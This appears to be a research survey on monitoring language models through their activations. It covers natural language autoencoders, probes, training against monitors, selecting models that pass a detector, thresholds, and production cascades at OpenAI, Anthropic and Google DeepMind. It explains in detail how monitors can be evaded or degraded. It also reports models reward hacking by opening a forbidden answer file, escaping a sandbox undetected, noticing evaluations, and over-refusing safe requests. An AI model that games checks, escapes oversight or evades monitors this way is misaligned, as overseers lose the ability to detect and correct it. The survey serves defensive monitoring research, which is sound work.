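Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for hidden codes by shuffling an explanation's points, paraphrasing it and translating it into French. The FVE fell only slightly, and the drop did not grow during training. This is good evidence against codes in spelling, word order or punctuation. But the check does not rule out the kind of code that Dingeto found, because a false word such as "mirror" could still help reconstruct the activation after being translated as "miroir".

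It is unclear how common private codes are in large models. Dingeto also trained an NLA on Pythia-160M, a small language model trained on ordinary text. Reconstruction depended on 48% of the words the NLA stated, but only 6% were true. His remedy is the extra training objective described earlier, which keeps chosen content in the monitored model easy to decode.

### Identifying an activation without explaining it

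*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) cites a result by Slava Chalnev, who independently developed a similar method. Using his written explanations, Chalnev retrieved the right activation from 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time. He took this mostly as confirmation that the cycle was working, not that the descriptions were good. Linear probes classified the same activations better.

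In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) tested whether explanations reflect arithmetic on activations. For word analogies such as "man is to king as woman is to queen", they subtracted the activation for "man" from the activation for "king" and added the activation for "woman". With activations from the words themselves, the explanations named the fourth word 80% to 87% of the time and almost never named the subtracted one. The verbalizer therefore responds systematically to an activation's direction, even when the activation is a combination that no text produced.

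Šekrst and Geld argue that identifying an activation in this sense is different from explaining it. They imagine an explanation which says that the state responds to apologetic vocabulary such as "sorry" and that its purpose is to break bad news gently. The first claim may be enough for the reconstructor. If so, the score would stay the same if the second claim were deleted or replaced with a false one that led to the same reconstruction. The score compares vectors, so it doesn't show whether the stated purpose is the real one.

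They apply the same argument to the deletion test. Every claim in that test was about the input text, so the test gives no evidence about claims such as "the model is trying to avoid detection". The results also fit a simpler account, in which words close to the right topic improve the reconstruction, and true claims are usually closer to that topic than false ones.

One objection is that changing "reward" to "penalty" did change the reconstruction, and the resulting direction changed the model's answers. Šekrst and Geld reply that this evidence comes from the intervention, since a wrong description that produced the same reconstruction would have scored just as high. They are right about the score, and even the successful intervention doesn't establish whether the state is a belief about the reward, a copy of the instruction or a tendency towards even numbers.

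More worryingly, they point out that independent checks are scarcest where operators most need them. Anthropic could confirm the language-switching hypothesis in its training data, but there may be no such record for a deployed model with a hidden goal. Researchers can still use the check that Smith and colleagues proposed for deception. An explanation that attributes a goal to the model implies how the model should behave in other situations, and researchers can test that without knowing what the model believes.

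### Improved training and its limits

Part of the problem is that predicting a single activation can leave useful information unrewarded. Lek and colleagues show this with a short calculation. For a random activation H and a prediction u, both of length 1,

average of ‖H − u‖² = 2 − 2u·μ

where μ is the average of all activations that fit the explanation. The best prediction points along μ and has an error of 2 − 2‖μ‖, so nothing except the average matters. Suppose H is equally likely to point up, down, left or right. An explanation that says "horizontal" rules out half the possibilities, but the average is still zero and the best possible error is still 2. The true and informative word earns nothing.

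Their alternative, Flow-NLA, gives the reconstructor a noisy copy of the activation along with the explanation, and rewards the verbalizer when the explanation helps remove the noise. In the example, "horizontal" now helps whenever the noise makes an upward activation look plausible. On three models, Flow-NLA kept most of the gain in useful information and produced fewer unsupported claims. On Gemma 3 12B, 60.8% of its claims were still unsupported, compared with 77.8% for a standard NLA that they trained themselves.

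Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, built tests that resemble an auditor's work on the open model Qwen3 8B:

- For latent knowledge, the NLA has to reveal something that the model picks up on but reports badly, such as a writer's native language. With almost every wording of the question, Qwen guessed better from explanations of a few activations than from the text itself.
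- For hint influence, a mark that has pointed to the right answer in 30 questions points to a wrong one in the next. A judge reads the explanation and has to decide whether the mark misled Qwen or whether it would have made the same mistake anyway.
- For fabrication, a broken tool makes a clerical task impossible, and Qwen invents the missing fact without admitting it. The explanation has to show signs that the fact is made up.

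Bazzani and Mossing then gave the verbalizer activations from 28 layers instead of one, plus a learned summary of earlier tokens. For the last 50 training steps, a language model also rewarded accurate claims and penalized false ones. The improved NLA beat the standard one on most tests, and the extra supervision made claims about the text substantially more accurate. Supervision throughout training worked less well because the verbalizer reduced its errors by becoming vague. For example, it described a text about a Korean language programme as an "academic event" with "language or cultural participation".

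None of the changes helped with hint influence or with guessing the age of a blog's author. The activations may contain little about either. Hint influence, for example, depends on what the model would have done with a different prompt. Performance on two other tasks, describing how the model solved a maths problem and guessing when a book was written, improved during the first 100 training steps and then declined while reconstruction kept improving. A developer who chose the version with the highest FVE would therefore get a tool that does worse on these two tasks than an earlier version.

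An NLA is also slow because it writes hundreds of tokens for each activation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to cover every token of a transcript longer than about 10,000 tokens. Bazzani and Mossing tried to reduce the computation by averaging activations over a window of tokens before explaining them. This made fabrications easier to detect until the window grew longer than the invented passage. But averaging obscured a secret word that a model had learned to conceal, because the word showed up mainly at the start of the model's reply. An auditor would need to know roughly how long a signal lasts before choosing the window.

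### What a reconstruction score can certify

A high score means that one particular reconstructor can predict much of the activation from the explanation, not that any single claim in the explanation is correct. In principle, an explanation could get a perfect score by quoting the entire input, because the monitored model computes the activation from that text. The length limit prevents this in long conversations, but even a short quotation can be enough to predict much of the activation. Bazzani and Mossing trained a reconstructor on only the last 12 tokens of the text, with no explanation, and it reached an FVE of 0.64. An NLA's score is more informative when compared with a baseline like this.

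The claims that matter most for safety may also have very little effect on the score. In the earlier example of 4,096 numbers, lying raises one number by 3. An explanation that wrongly calls a lie honest would add 3² = 9 to the squared error, out of a total variance of about 4,098, which lowers the variance explained by 0.002. In Dingeto's audit, which used a somewhat different scale, 5% of edits that should have had no effect moved the score by more than 0.017. With noise of that size, a false claim about honesty could easily go unnoticed.

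An auditor who finds an alarming claim should therefore set the score aside and test the claim itself. The checks answer different questions:

| Question | Check | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Is the claim true of the text? | Compare it with the transcript | Claims about the model's reasoning, which the transcript may not settle |
| Does the reconstruction depend on it? | Replace it with a false alternative and score the explanation again | Claims with small effects, and codes that look like real dependence |
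| Does it carry the same meaning outside the trained pair? | Repeat the test with a separately trained reconstructor | Falsehoods that both reconstructors find useful |
| Is the concept readable from the activation? | Train a probe on labelled examples | Confounds, and concepts without reliable labels |
| Does the concept affect behaviour? | Steer with the difference between the original and edited reconstructions, and compare with random directions | Whether the model relies on the concept in normal operation |

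Šekrst and Geld recommend separating claims that identify an activation from claims about its purpose, and marking claims about purpose as hypotheses until they pass an intervention test. They also want auditors to report how often the NLA's checkable claims are false, and to treat that rate as the minimum error rate for claims that nobody can check. By that standard, a single mention of deception is a reason to investigate a model, but auditors can't clear a model just because one explanation leaves deception out.

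## What happens when a model or a text is optimized against the monitor

A monitor that works on ordinary behaviour may fail once a model or text is optimized to lower its score, which can happen in three ways. A developer may train the model with the monitor's score as part of the objective. An adversary may leave the model unchanged and choose an input, or edit a text, to get a low score. Or a developer may test many finished models and keep only those that pass. All three can lower the score without making misconduct rarer, but how likely that is depends on which method is used.

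### Training that uses the monitor's score

Suppose a developer tries to make a model write fewer harmful answers by subtracting a probe's harmfulness score from the model's reward. Training can lower the score by making harmful answers less likely, as intended. It can also lower the score by changing the model's activations for a harmful answer, so that the probe no longer detects it even though the answer is just as harmful.

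Both routes appear in the gradient, the signal that tells training how to adjust each parameter. If s is the probe's score, p(text) is the probability that the model writes a given text, and E is the average over the texts it writes, then

∇E[s] = E[s ∇log p(text)] + E[∇s]

The term with log p(text) changes how often the model writes each text. The term E[∇s] acts directly on the activations, changing the score even when the text stays the same. A developer can remove E[∇s] by treating the score as a fixed number, like any other reward.

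Fel and colleagues compared training with and without this direct gradient. In one experiment, they trained two models, Mistral 7B and a version of Llama 3 8B with its refusals removed, to give less harmful answers to harmful requests. One method sent the gradient through a probe on the model's own activations. Another computed the difference between the mean activations for harmful and safe answers in a frozen copy of the original model, then used this direction to score the frozen copy's activations on each new answer and used the score as the reward. Training could then change the answers but not how the frozen copy represented them. The table gives an automatic grader's harmfulness rating and the AUROC on the trained model of a probe fitted before training and left unchanged.

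| Training signal | Harmfulness (Mistral) | Original probe (Mistral) | Harmfulness (Llama) | Original probe (Llama) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.70 | 0.87 | 0.71 | 0.87 |
| Probe on the model itself, with the direct gradient | 0.16 | 0.64 | 0.19 | 0.52 |
| Difference of means on a frozen copy | 0.01 | 0.84 | 0.01 | 0.85 |

Training with the frozen copy produced a less harmful model and a more reliable monitor than training with the direct gradient. However, the models trained with the frozen copy refused 14% to 20% of a set of safe requests, compared with 2% to 10% for the direct gradient. Training can also still optimize the text against a frozen copy. In longer runs, the answers turned into moralizing passages or repeated refusals, which got low harmfulness scores but were of little use.

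These two methods differ in more than the gradient, so Fel and colleagues also ran controls. When they used the same probe as a reward without the direct gradient, its AUROC stayed between 0.84 and 0.86. When they added the direct gradient to a run that had been using only the frozen copy, the original probe's AUROC fell by 0.15 on Mistral, to 0.67, and by 0.10 on Llama, to 0.74. The direct gradient therefore probably caused the drop, although each setting had only one run.

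A second experiment, with three runs per method, supports the same conclusion. Qwen3.5 9B had to solve arithmetic puzzles whose answers were in a file it was told not to open. Ordinary reinforcement learning raised the share of attempts that opened the file from about 15% to 100% within ten updates. Subtracting an internal score from the reward nearly eliminated this behavior, and the model solved 96% to 98% of the puzzles honestly. The original probe's accuracy at recognizing the prohibited action fell from 0.98 to 0.57, close to guessing, when training used the direct gradient, and to between 0.87 and 0.90 when it did not. A newly fitted linear probe reached 0.97 to 0.98 in every case.

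The original probe stayed largely reliable when no gradient passed through its score, though its performance fell from 0.98 to 0.87. Duan's results for ordinary updates suggest that a fall of this size might be serious at a strict threshold.

A monitor can also influence training through the labels. In *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, Cundy and Gleave (2025) used a lie detector to help label training data. The models either became honest or kept deceiving undetected in over 85% of responses. The outcome depended on the detector's accuracy, how freely training explored new responses, and how closely it kept the model to its starting point.

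### Five levels of monitoring

When the original probe fails, another method may still detect the concept. Fel and colleagues distinguish five levels of monitoring, each letting the operator change more of the original monitor than the last.

| Level | Monitor | What the operator needs after training |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The original probe, unchanged | Nothing new |
| 2 | A new linear probe at the same layer | Labelled examples run through the trained model |
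| 3 | A new nonlinear probe at the same layer | Labelled examples run through the trained model |
| 4 | A new probe at a different layer | Labelled examples run through the trained model |
| 5 | A different model that reads the input or output | A monitor for text, or for the other model's activations |

Success at level 5 doesn't show that the trained model's own activations contain the concept. Zhang and colleagues' falsification probe, which was tested on another model's reports, works at this level.

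Fel and colleagues saw three things happen to a concept under training pressure, and they show up at different levels. They are easiest to see in a version of the bird experiment described earlier in which the whole vision network was trained. With ordinary training, accuracy on the worst combination of bird and background was 51.6%. Penalizing reliance on the background raised it to between 93% and 97.7%.

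Training against a monitor can change the direction along which a network represents a concept. The original probe then becomes less reliable, but a new linear probe can find the concept again, as can happen with ordinary drift. When the penalty acted on one fixed direction, the network began to represent the background along a different one. In the harmfulness experiment, the original probe on Mistral fell to an AUROC of 0.30 after 400 updates with the direct gradient, so it usually ranked harmful answers below safe ones, while new linear probes scored 0.83 to 0.87.

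Training can also erase the concept from a layer. Some penalties on the vision network's last layer left the original probe's AUROC near 1.0, but the penalties with the best accuracy on birds lowered it towards chance, and a new nonlinear probe also failed to detect the background. The network had stopped encoding the background in that layer, which is harmless if the background was only a shortcut. If training erased a model's representation of harmful requests in the same way, a developer would lose information about whether the model recognizes them.

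Finally, the concept can remain in a form that no linear probe can read. Suppose two numbers in the activation are each +1 or −1 equally often, and they have the same sign when the background is water and opposite signs when it is land. Each number then averages zero for both backgrounds, so a linear probe can do no better than guess, but the product of the two numbers always identifies the background. Fel and colleagues found something similar after they equalized the class means at a middle layer of the vision network. The original probe had an AUROC of 0.44 and a new linear probe 0.59, but a nonlinear probe scored above 0.98. Linear probes worked again two layers later, so the network had converted the concept back into a linear form.

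Frequently updating the monitored direction doesn't necessarily prevent this. In a small simulated network, Fel and colleagues removed a concept's direction and recomputed it at regular intervals. With long intervals, a linear form of the concept returned. With short intervals, a linear probe explained almost none of the concept's variance, but a nonlinear probe explained 99% of it, and the network kept using the concept as before.

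The language models showed much less of this. In the harmfulness experiment, nonlinear probes improved on new linear ones by only 0.02 to 0.04, and by similar amounts in a model trained without a penalty for harm. When another experiment penalized a model's reliance on sycophancy, the original direction's AUROC fell from 0.981 to 0.931, while a new linear probe kept a perfect AUROC throughout. Across the experiments, new linear probes recovered the concept in most settings.

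This is encouraging, but the new probes depended on labelled examples of behaviours that the researchers could recognize. An operator who suspects a hidden goal may have no such examples from the trained model. Fel and colleagues also say that there may be outcomes other than the three they describe, and that it is still unknown whether the results hold for the largest models and training runs.

### Selecting models that pass

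A developer can use a monitor without including its score in training. The Alignment Forum post *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different* proposes running the monitor only at the end of training, discarding any model that fails, and training another with a different method.

In the post's example, only 10% of the available training methods produce an aligned model, and the test passes 90% of aligned models and 10% of misaligned ones. Of 1,000 trained models, 90 of the 100 aligned ones would pass, and so would 90 of the 900 misaligned ones. A model that passes therefore has a 50% chance of being aligned. Since 18% of models pass, the developer would have to train between five and six on average to get one that passes.

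Training against the test may not give the same 50% chance of alignment. If every misaligned model that fails is a small adjustment away from a misaligned model that passes, training will tend to make that adjustment, and the chance of alignment will stay near 10%. The post concludes that detectors are useful for validation but that training against them is "doomed".

That conclusion is too strong for behaviours that researchers can check independently, because training changed what the models did as well as their scores. The models trained on the frozen copy's score were also much less harmful on a separate set of requests. The models that learned not to open the prohibited file opened a forbidden file in chess puzzles in at most 0.4% of episodes, down from 30% before training. These experiments don't show whether this carries over to misalignment that no independent test can detect.

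A commenter on the post points out that selection has a weakness too. The calculation assumes that each training method succeeds or fails independently, but in reality most may work or almost none may. In the extreme case, there is a 10% chance that every method works and a 90% chance that none does. If the first model passes, it has a 50% chance of being aligned, as before. If the first fails and the second passes, the second has only a 10% chance of being aligned, because the first failure was evidence that no method works. After two failures and a pass, the chance is about 1%. A developer who keeps trying until a model passes, and ignores the failures, will overestimate how safe that model is.

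During selection, developers also usually use earlier scores to decide what to try next, as the post acknowledges, and this lets the search adapt to the test. Fel and colleagues mention a related risk, that developers may adjust rewards and training settings after seeing misconduct, which puts indirect pressure on a monitor even if its score never enters the objective.

A reply, *When is it better to train on the alignment proxy*, argues that some measures of alignment are better used in training and others better held in reserve. A developer could follow this advice by training against one probe and keeping another for the final test, but the two probes need to differ enough that training against one doesn't also defeat the other. When Fel and colleagues backpropagated through a probe at layer 19, the original probes at other layers from about layer 6 onward also lost accuracy, so a reserved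 probe at one of those layers would have failed too.

### Editing the explanation

An adversary can also change only the text that an auditor relies on, without changing the model. Dingeto tested this with written explanations of activations. Replacing a true word in an explanation with a false one normally lowers the reconstruction score slightly. When he chose the replacements to keep the score high, about 87% of that drop disappeared, so an auditor who trusted the score would have had little reason to doubt the false explanations.

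The monitored activation was the same as before, so an auditor could instead use a probe to check whether it contained the word. This worked only if the model had learned to keep such words readable. Dingeto's training method for this, RECAP (Readable Encodings via Co-trained Auxiliary Predictors), adds linear predictors to a chosen layer and minimizes

L = L_text + w L_content

where L_text is the ordinary loss for predicting the next token, L_content is the predictors' error in identifying chosen content, and w sets how much the content matters. Unlike the training in the previous experiments, this changes the model to make a concept easier to read.

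A new probe detected the edited falsehoods with an AUROC of 0.95 on the small model Pythia-160M with RECAP, and 0.51 on a matched model without RECAP. The probes on both models used activations that the editor couldn't change, but detection also required those activations to contain the relevant content in a readable form. In a harder test, the editor had access to the probe and chose falsehoods to fool it too. The AUROC was then 0.91 with RECAP and 0.24 without it.

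Keeping 64 chosen words readable raised the loss on ordinary text by 0.010, too little to distinguish from zero over three runs. Keeping 512 words readable raised it by 0.14 to 0.20. With 512 rare words, the predictors could get a low error by always predicting "absent", and only a new probe showed that the words had not become readable. Weighting the present and absent cases equally in the predictors' loss fixed this.

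The protection did not extend to words outside the chosen set, on which the probe's AUROC was 0.66 with RECAP and 0.70 without it. Dingeto could check automatically whether a word occurred in a passage, but to protect a concept like deception, a developer would need reliable deception labels during training. RECAP also doesn't guarantee that the model uses the readable copy. When Dingeto altered the activation at the monitored point, the model's behaviour hardly changed, and he warns that a model might do the relevant computation elsewhere.

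The more basic limit is that this test optimized only the text, not the activations. It doesn't show that a RECAP probe would still work after a model was trained to lower the probe's score, or on inputs chosen to change the activations it reads. Dingeto cites earlier work in which optimization defeated monitors that read activations directly.

### Concealment in the brain scanner

People undergoing a brain scan can deliberately change the activity being recorded. In *Lying in the scanner*, Ganis, Rosenfeld and colleagues (2011) detected deception in individual participants with 100% accuracy when the participants did not try to beat the test, and with 33% accuracy when they did.

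Uncapher, Boyd-Meredith and colleagues (2015), in *Goal-Directed Modulation of Neural Memory Patterns*, trained a classifier on truthful responses to decode whether people recognized a face. On other truthful responses, its accuracy was reliably above chance (50%). When people tried to conceal their memories, its accuracy fell, in some cases to below chance. In those cases the information was still present, as with Jayabahu's reversed probe.

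In later studies, the effect of mental countermeasures depended on the signal analyzed. *The effect of mental countermeasures on neuroimaging-based concealed information tests* (2019) reports that they significantly reduced the accuracy of analyses of selected brain regions but not of whole-brain analyses, which were less accurate to begin with. *The effect of mental countermeasures on a novel brain‐based feedback concealed information test* (Zheng, Cheng and colleagues, 2022) used electrical recordings of brain activity and reports that concealment weakened one signal while another still gave an AUROC of 0.86.

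These studies suggest that near-perfect accuracy on cooperative subjects is weak evidence of accuracy on uncooperative ones. They did not compare decoders with encoding models, so they don't favour either.

### Whether modelling the activations makes a monitor harder to fool

An encoding model may withstand optimization better than a linear probe. The probe's score depends on only one direction, so shifting the activation along that direction can hide a lie regardless of the rest of the activation. An encoding model used as a generative classifier can also check whether the activation fits any of its classes. If inputs that fool classifiers usually produce unusual activations, this check should catch many of them.

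Researchers have tested the idea on images, but the comparison was hard to make for a long time because simple generative classifiers were poor at recognizing natural photographs. *Are Generative Classifiers More Robust to Adversarial Attacks?* (2018) built generative classifiers from deep neural networks and found them more robust than ordinary deep classifiers, which predict the label from the image. *Generative Classifiers as a Basis for Trustworthy Image Classification* (2020) also found that an attacker had to change an image more to fool a generative classifier, and more still to get past a check for unusual images. But once an attack succeeded, the generative classifier could be even more confident in its wrong answer, so an operator could not rely on low confidence as a warning.

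For the simplest monitors, the advantage comes entirely from the check for unusual activations. If a Gaussian generative classifier and a linear probe have the same weights, any change that lowers one score lowers the other by the same amount. Suppose optimization moves a lie from (3, 2) to (3, 4) in the earlier example with correlated numbers, where honest statements average (1, 2) and deceptive ones (3, 2). Its log-likelihood ratio falls from 5.6 to −3.3, so both monitors now classify it as honest. Its squared Mahalanobis distance from the honest mean is 4.4, below the threshold of 9.2, so the check misses it too. The check would catch a move to (3, 9), but the lie can evade both monitors without moving that far.

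How a monitor learns its weights can still matter, especially when the data contain a confound, and this is a practical concern even without an adversary. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), which tested monitors for misuse in cybersecurity, concludes that distribution shift remains difficult for both probes and language models used as classifiers.

Li, Kumar and Pathak (2025), in *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions*, give a reason to expect a generative classifier to do better. An ordinary classifier can get most training examples right by using a confound, and then learns little more from those examples. A generative classifier has to predict the whole input from the label, so it keeps learning about the features that matter. The table compares the accuracy of the two kinds of classifier on five benchmarks. "Hard cases" are the group with the lowest accuracy,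 data from a new source, or both.

| Benchmark | Standard, ordinary cases | Generative, ordinary cases | Standard, hard cases | Generative, hard cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds on land or water | 88.8% | 96.8% | 32.2% | 79.4% |
| Hair colour in portraits | 92.4% | 91.2% | 50.5% | 69.4% |
| Tissue slides from a new hospital | 95.2% | 98.3% | 78.3% | 90.8% |
| Satellite images | 51.1% | 62.8% | 27.5% | 35.8% |
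| Toxic comments | 90.6% | 79.8% | 53.3% | 61.4% |

The generative classifier always did better on the hard cases, though by varying margins. On hair colour, a standard classifier trained on rebalanced data scored almost the same as the generative classifier, at 68.9%. The toxic comments benchmark is the only one that uses text, so it is the closest to monitoring a language model. On that benchmark, the generative classifier gained 8 points on the hard cases but lost almost 11 on ordinary ones, which could mean many more false alarms.

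To see when the advantage appears, Li and colleagues simulated data with one feature that identified the class, a confound that agreed with it 90% of the time, and 1,024 features of pure noise. They compared logistic regression with the Gaussian classifier described above. When the true feature varied little within each class (standard deviation 0.15), the Gaussian classifier barely used the confound after 16 training examples, while logistic regression relied on it until it had thousands of examples. When they raised the standard deviation to 0.6, the Gaussian classifier did worse than logistic regression on both ordinary and hard cases.

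Generative classifiers therefore favour whichever feature varies least within a class, which could be the wrong feature for detecting deception. Lies differ in subject, method and purpose, so their effect on activations may vary a great deal. An instruction to lie, or a particular answer word, may have a much more consistent effect, so a generative classifier could depend on such a confound even more than a probe would.

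Li and colleagues cite evidence that a monitor can resist chosen inputs without resisting confounds. Neither property is much evidence of how the monitor will hold up under training pressure, which can change the activations themselves. In the harmfulness experiment, the difference of means on Mistral rotated by about 50 degrees under the frozen copy's reward, but the original probe still had an AUROC of 0.84. An encoding model fitted before such a change might predict the new activations badly and raise false alarms, even where an old probe remained usable.

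No published experiment appears to settle the matter for language models. In particular, the following head-to-head tests seem to be missing:

- training one model against a decoding probe and another against a generative classifier, with the same concept, data and layer, and then comparing what each monitor still detects;
- choosing inputs to lower each monitor's score, with equal effort and the same false positive rate;
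- selecting finished models with each monitor and checking how many of those that pass still misbehave;
- training a monitored model to make its written explanations look harmless, as opposed to editing the explanations afterwards.

Fel and colleagues tested probes and differences of means, Dingeto edited text, and the studies of generative classifiers used images and text, not a language model's activations. The claim that a monitor that models p(activation | concept) is harder to game is therefore still a conjecture, and the equal-weights case shows that it can't hold for every generative classifier.

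## Setting thresholds and combining monitors in deployment

Even if nothing is optimized against a monitor, it can be useless in deployment because misconduct is rare. Suppose a service handles a million turns a day, where a turn is one reply or action by the model. If ten turns are bad and the monitor catches 90% of bad turns, it raises 9 true alarms. With a false positive rate of 1%, it also raises about 10,000 false alarms, so fewer than one alarm in 1,000 is real. If the operator can lower the false positive rate to 0.01% without losing detections, about 100 false alarms remain and one alarm in 12 is real. If each alarm takes ten minutes to review, this reduces the number of full-time reviewers needed from more than 200 to about two.

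If π is the share of turns that are bad, r the detection rate and f the false positive rate, then

share of alarms that are real = πr / (πr + (1 − π)f)

For half the alarms to be real, f has to be about as small as πr, which is 0.0009% in this example.

The same monitor works well where misconduct is common. *Models know when they're reward hacking* (Goodfire, 2026) found reward hacking in 50% to 96% of attempts by three open models on three benchmarks, counting behaviour such as reasoning about hidden tests and copying remembered solutions. If half of all attempts are bad, 99% of the alarms from a monitor with 90% detection and a 1% false positive rate are correct. A threshold that works for finding reward hacking in a training run may therefore produce far too many false alarms when used to find sabotage in ordinary traffic, where it is rare.

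Operators usually reach very low false-alarm rates by checking each alarm with a second monitor. Suppose a probe catches 95% of bad turns and flags 1% of harmless ones, and a reviewing model confirms 95% of the true alarms and 1% of the false ones. Together they catch 9 of the 10 bad turns and raise about 100 false alarms, as the stricter monitor did. This result depends on the monitors making different mistakes. If the reviewing model shares many of the probe's mistakes and confirms 10% of its 10,000 false alarms, 1,000 remain.

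### What counts as one alarm

AUROC doesn't show whether a monitor is usable, because it averages over all thresholds, including many that no operator could use in practice. It also doesn't specify what counts as one case. In *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, Gao (2026) points out that the false alarm rate per task is what matters to operators, while researchers often measure the rate per row of a dataset. If an agent makes ten harmless attempts at a task and each has an independent 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is 40%. With 20 attempts, it is 64%.

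Gao audited monitors on four tasks. For each, he fixed the threshold on one set of harmless cases, allowing up to 5% or 10% false alarms, then tested it once on other cases. The table shows the results for monitors that combine activations with features of the text.

| What the monitor predicts | AUROC | Caught, 5% budget | Caught, 10% budget | Actual false alarms, 10% budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
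| Whether an input is high-stakes | 0.957 | 64.2% | 74.2% | 2.3% |
| Whether a model will refuse a request | 0.935 | 71.9% | 78.2% | 9.1% |
| Whether an agent will obey an instruction planted in a tool's output | 0.799 | 2.6% | 57.9% | 20.0% |
| Whether a browser agent will fail its task | 0.871 | no threshold | no threshold | no threshold |

None of the monitors met Gao's standard of catching 80% of cases at both budgets. On the third task, from a benchmark called AgentDojo, the results also depended heavily on whether Gao evaluated single attempts or whole cases of ten attempts. Another monitor, which averaged activations over the whole request, had an AUROC of 0.92 on single attempts. But when Gao set the threshold using the highest score among the harmless attempts in each case, the monitor at the 5% budget caught none of the 38 cases that contained an unsafe attempt.

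The threshold for the 10% budget didn't carry over from calibration to test cases on AgentDojo either. The combined monitor flagged 20% of the harmless cases, and the monitor using activations alone flagged 18.7%. Gao calculates that a gap as large as the one for activations alone would occur by chance only about 0.2% of the time if the calibration and test cases came from the same distribution. An overall rate can also hide uneven errors. At the 5% budget, a text-only monitor raised two false alarms, both on tasks in a simulated Slack workspace, so its false positive rate was 2.7% overall but 14.3% on the Slack tasks.

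For the browser agent, Gao had too few harmless cases to set a threshold at all. Suppose an operator uses the highest score among m independent harmless cases as the threshold. The chance that the true false positive rate still exceeds the budget α is (1 − α)^m, so keeping that chance below δ requires

m ≥ log δ / log(1 − α)

With δ at 5%, a 5% budget requires 59 harmless cases and a 10% budget requires 29. Gao had 23, too few for either. The same formula gives 299 cases for a 1% budget and about 30,000 for the 0.01% budget in the opening example. The cases have to come from separate tasks, because 30,000 turns from a few long conversations would be far from independent. Even with enough independent cases, a threshold set at the highest harmless score might be so high that no bad case exceeds it.

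Choosing the probe with the best AUROC can also be a mistake. In an exploratory test on refusals, Gao trained a probe specifically for false positive rates up to 10%. Its AUROC was lower than the original probe's (0.918 versus 0.934), but at the 10% limit it caught more refusals (81.1% versus 77.8%) with fewer false alarms. A version trained for a 5% limit did worse than the original, so this method isn't dependable.

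Adding activations to the text features improved detection on two of the four tasks. At the 5% budget, it raised the share caught from 37.8% to 64.2% for high-stakes inputs and from 61.3% to 71.9% for refusals. On AgentDojo it brought no detectable improvement. The part of the audit most relevant to agents is small, with one 7-billion-parameter model, one kind of attack and two fewer unsafe cases than Gao had planned for. The audit's budgets are also far looser than most operators could accept. It is good evidence that an operator has to test the threshold itself, but weak evidence of how often activation monitors fail.

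### The systems in use

OpenAI is the clearest example of a company using probes against misalignment. *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (October 2026) describes a system that monitors OpenAI's internal traffic in layers, starting with activation probes, followed by a reviewing model, an investigating agent, a further automated investigation and then people. According to *Rogue AI Agents* (2026), a post by an interpretability researcher, the probes run on every token the model writes and escalate suspicious cases. OpenAI tests the system on recorded incidents and simulated attacks, and audits current traffic.

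Anthropic and Google DeepMind described similar arrangements in January 2026, but for misuse, where the user is the adversary. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) describes Anthropic's system, which was built to stop users from getting help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A linear probe screens every exchange and passes the ones it flags to a second stage, which combines a probe with a separate language model. Because the first stage only escalates exchanges, it can flag many harmless ones without refusing them.

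In an earlier version of the system, the first stage was a language model that used about a third as much compute as the second stage and passed about 10% of traffic on to it. If the second stage uses 1 unit of compute for each exchange it checks, the first stage used 0.33 units per exchange and the second averaged 0.1, so the first stage accounted for about 77% of the total. Replacing it with a probe removes most of that compute, because the probe reuses activations the model has already computed. With probes, the system used an eighth as much compute as the earlier version and less than a fortieth as much as running one large classifier on all traffic.

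When Cunningham and colleagues ran their final system on real traffic without letting it block anything, it flagged 0.05% of exchanges, or 500 per million. In over 1,700 hours of attempts to break the system, nobody found a single method that extracted detailed answers to all eight target questions. If 10 in a million exchanges were bad and the system caught 9 of them, about one flag in 55 would be correct. That may be acceptable when a flag means a refusal, since the user can rephrase the question. It is harder to accept when each flag starts an investigation into whether a model is misaligned.

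*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* describes Google DeepMind's probes for detecting requests to help with cyberattacks, and sets two thresholds on the probe's score. Requests that score below the lower threshold pass, those above the upper one are classified as attacks, and a language model decides the cases in between. With about 8% of cases going to the language model, the combination made fewer errors than either the probe or the language model alone, although the error bars were wide. In one comparison, the combination cost about a fiftieth as much as using the language model for everything.

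Probes can miss harmful content in long inputs. A linear probe that averaged over all tokens missed 99% of attacks in long inputs, while a design that took the highest average over any ten consecutive tokens missed 3%. None of the designs did much to stop attackers who adapted to the monitor.

It's unclear how much of this success carries over to misalignment. Anthropic and Google DeepMind could write or collect harmful requests to train on, but confirmed examples of spontaneous deception are scarce. The activations that the probe reads are also produced by the misaligned agent itself, and later training may change them. The two companies' results are better evidence for the order of the stages and the savings than for any particular detection rate for deception.

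No company appears to have published a comparable cascade built on an encoding model. The closest example in production is at Anthropic. Its interpretability team wrote in December 2026 that tools for turning activations into text inform its production monitors but are not reliable enough to be the primary defence.

### When models write down less of their reasoning

The later stages of these systems mostly read text, and text is becoming less informative. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, report that many of the properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening, some faster than they expected. A Chinese news report on the findings, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), gives several of the figures:

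- Without writing down any working, GPT-6 Astra solved maths problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The previous best was about 6 minutes.
- AISI asked models to break out of a simulated sandbox, an environment that restricts what they can do, while a monitor read only their actions. In the weakest sandbox, Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped without an alarm in 45% of the attempts it carried out, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. It refused to try in 64% of runs, which the 45% leaves out, and its safeguards were off.
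- In one pre-deployment test, the same model considered whether it was being evaluated in 96% of runs.

These results concern monitors of text and actions. They strengthen the case for reading activations, because a model that solves a problem without writing anything down still has to compute the solution internally. But they don't show that a probe could find a plan to deceive in those activations. Taylor, summarising AISI's May 2026 report *Loss of Oversight*, calls methods that read a model's internals a promising backstop, but not yet mature enough to make up for losses elsewhere.

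Evaluation awareness could also affect thresholds. If a model nearly always suspects it is being tested during tests but not in real use, its activations may differ between the two, and a threshold set on test data may not work in deployment. This is a conjecture, but an operator can check it by comparing monitor scores on harmless test runs with scores on harmless real runs.

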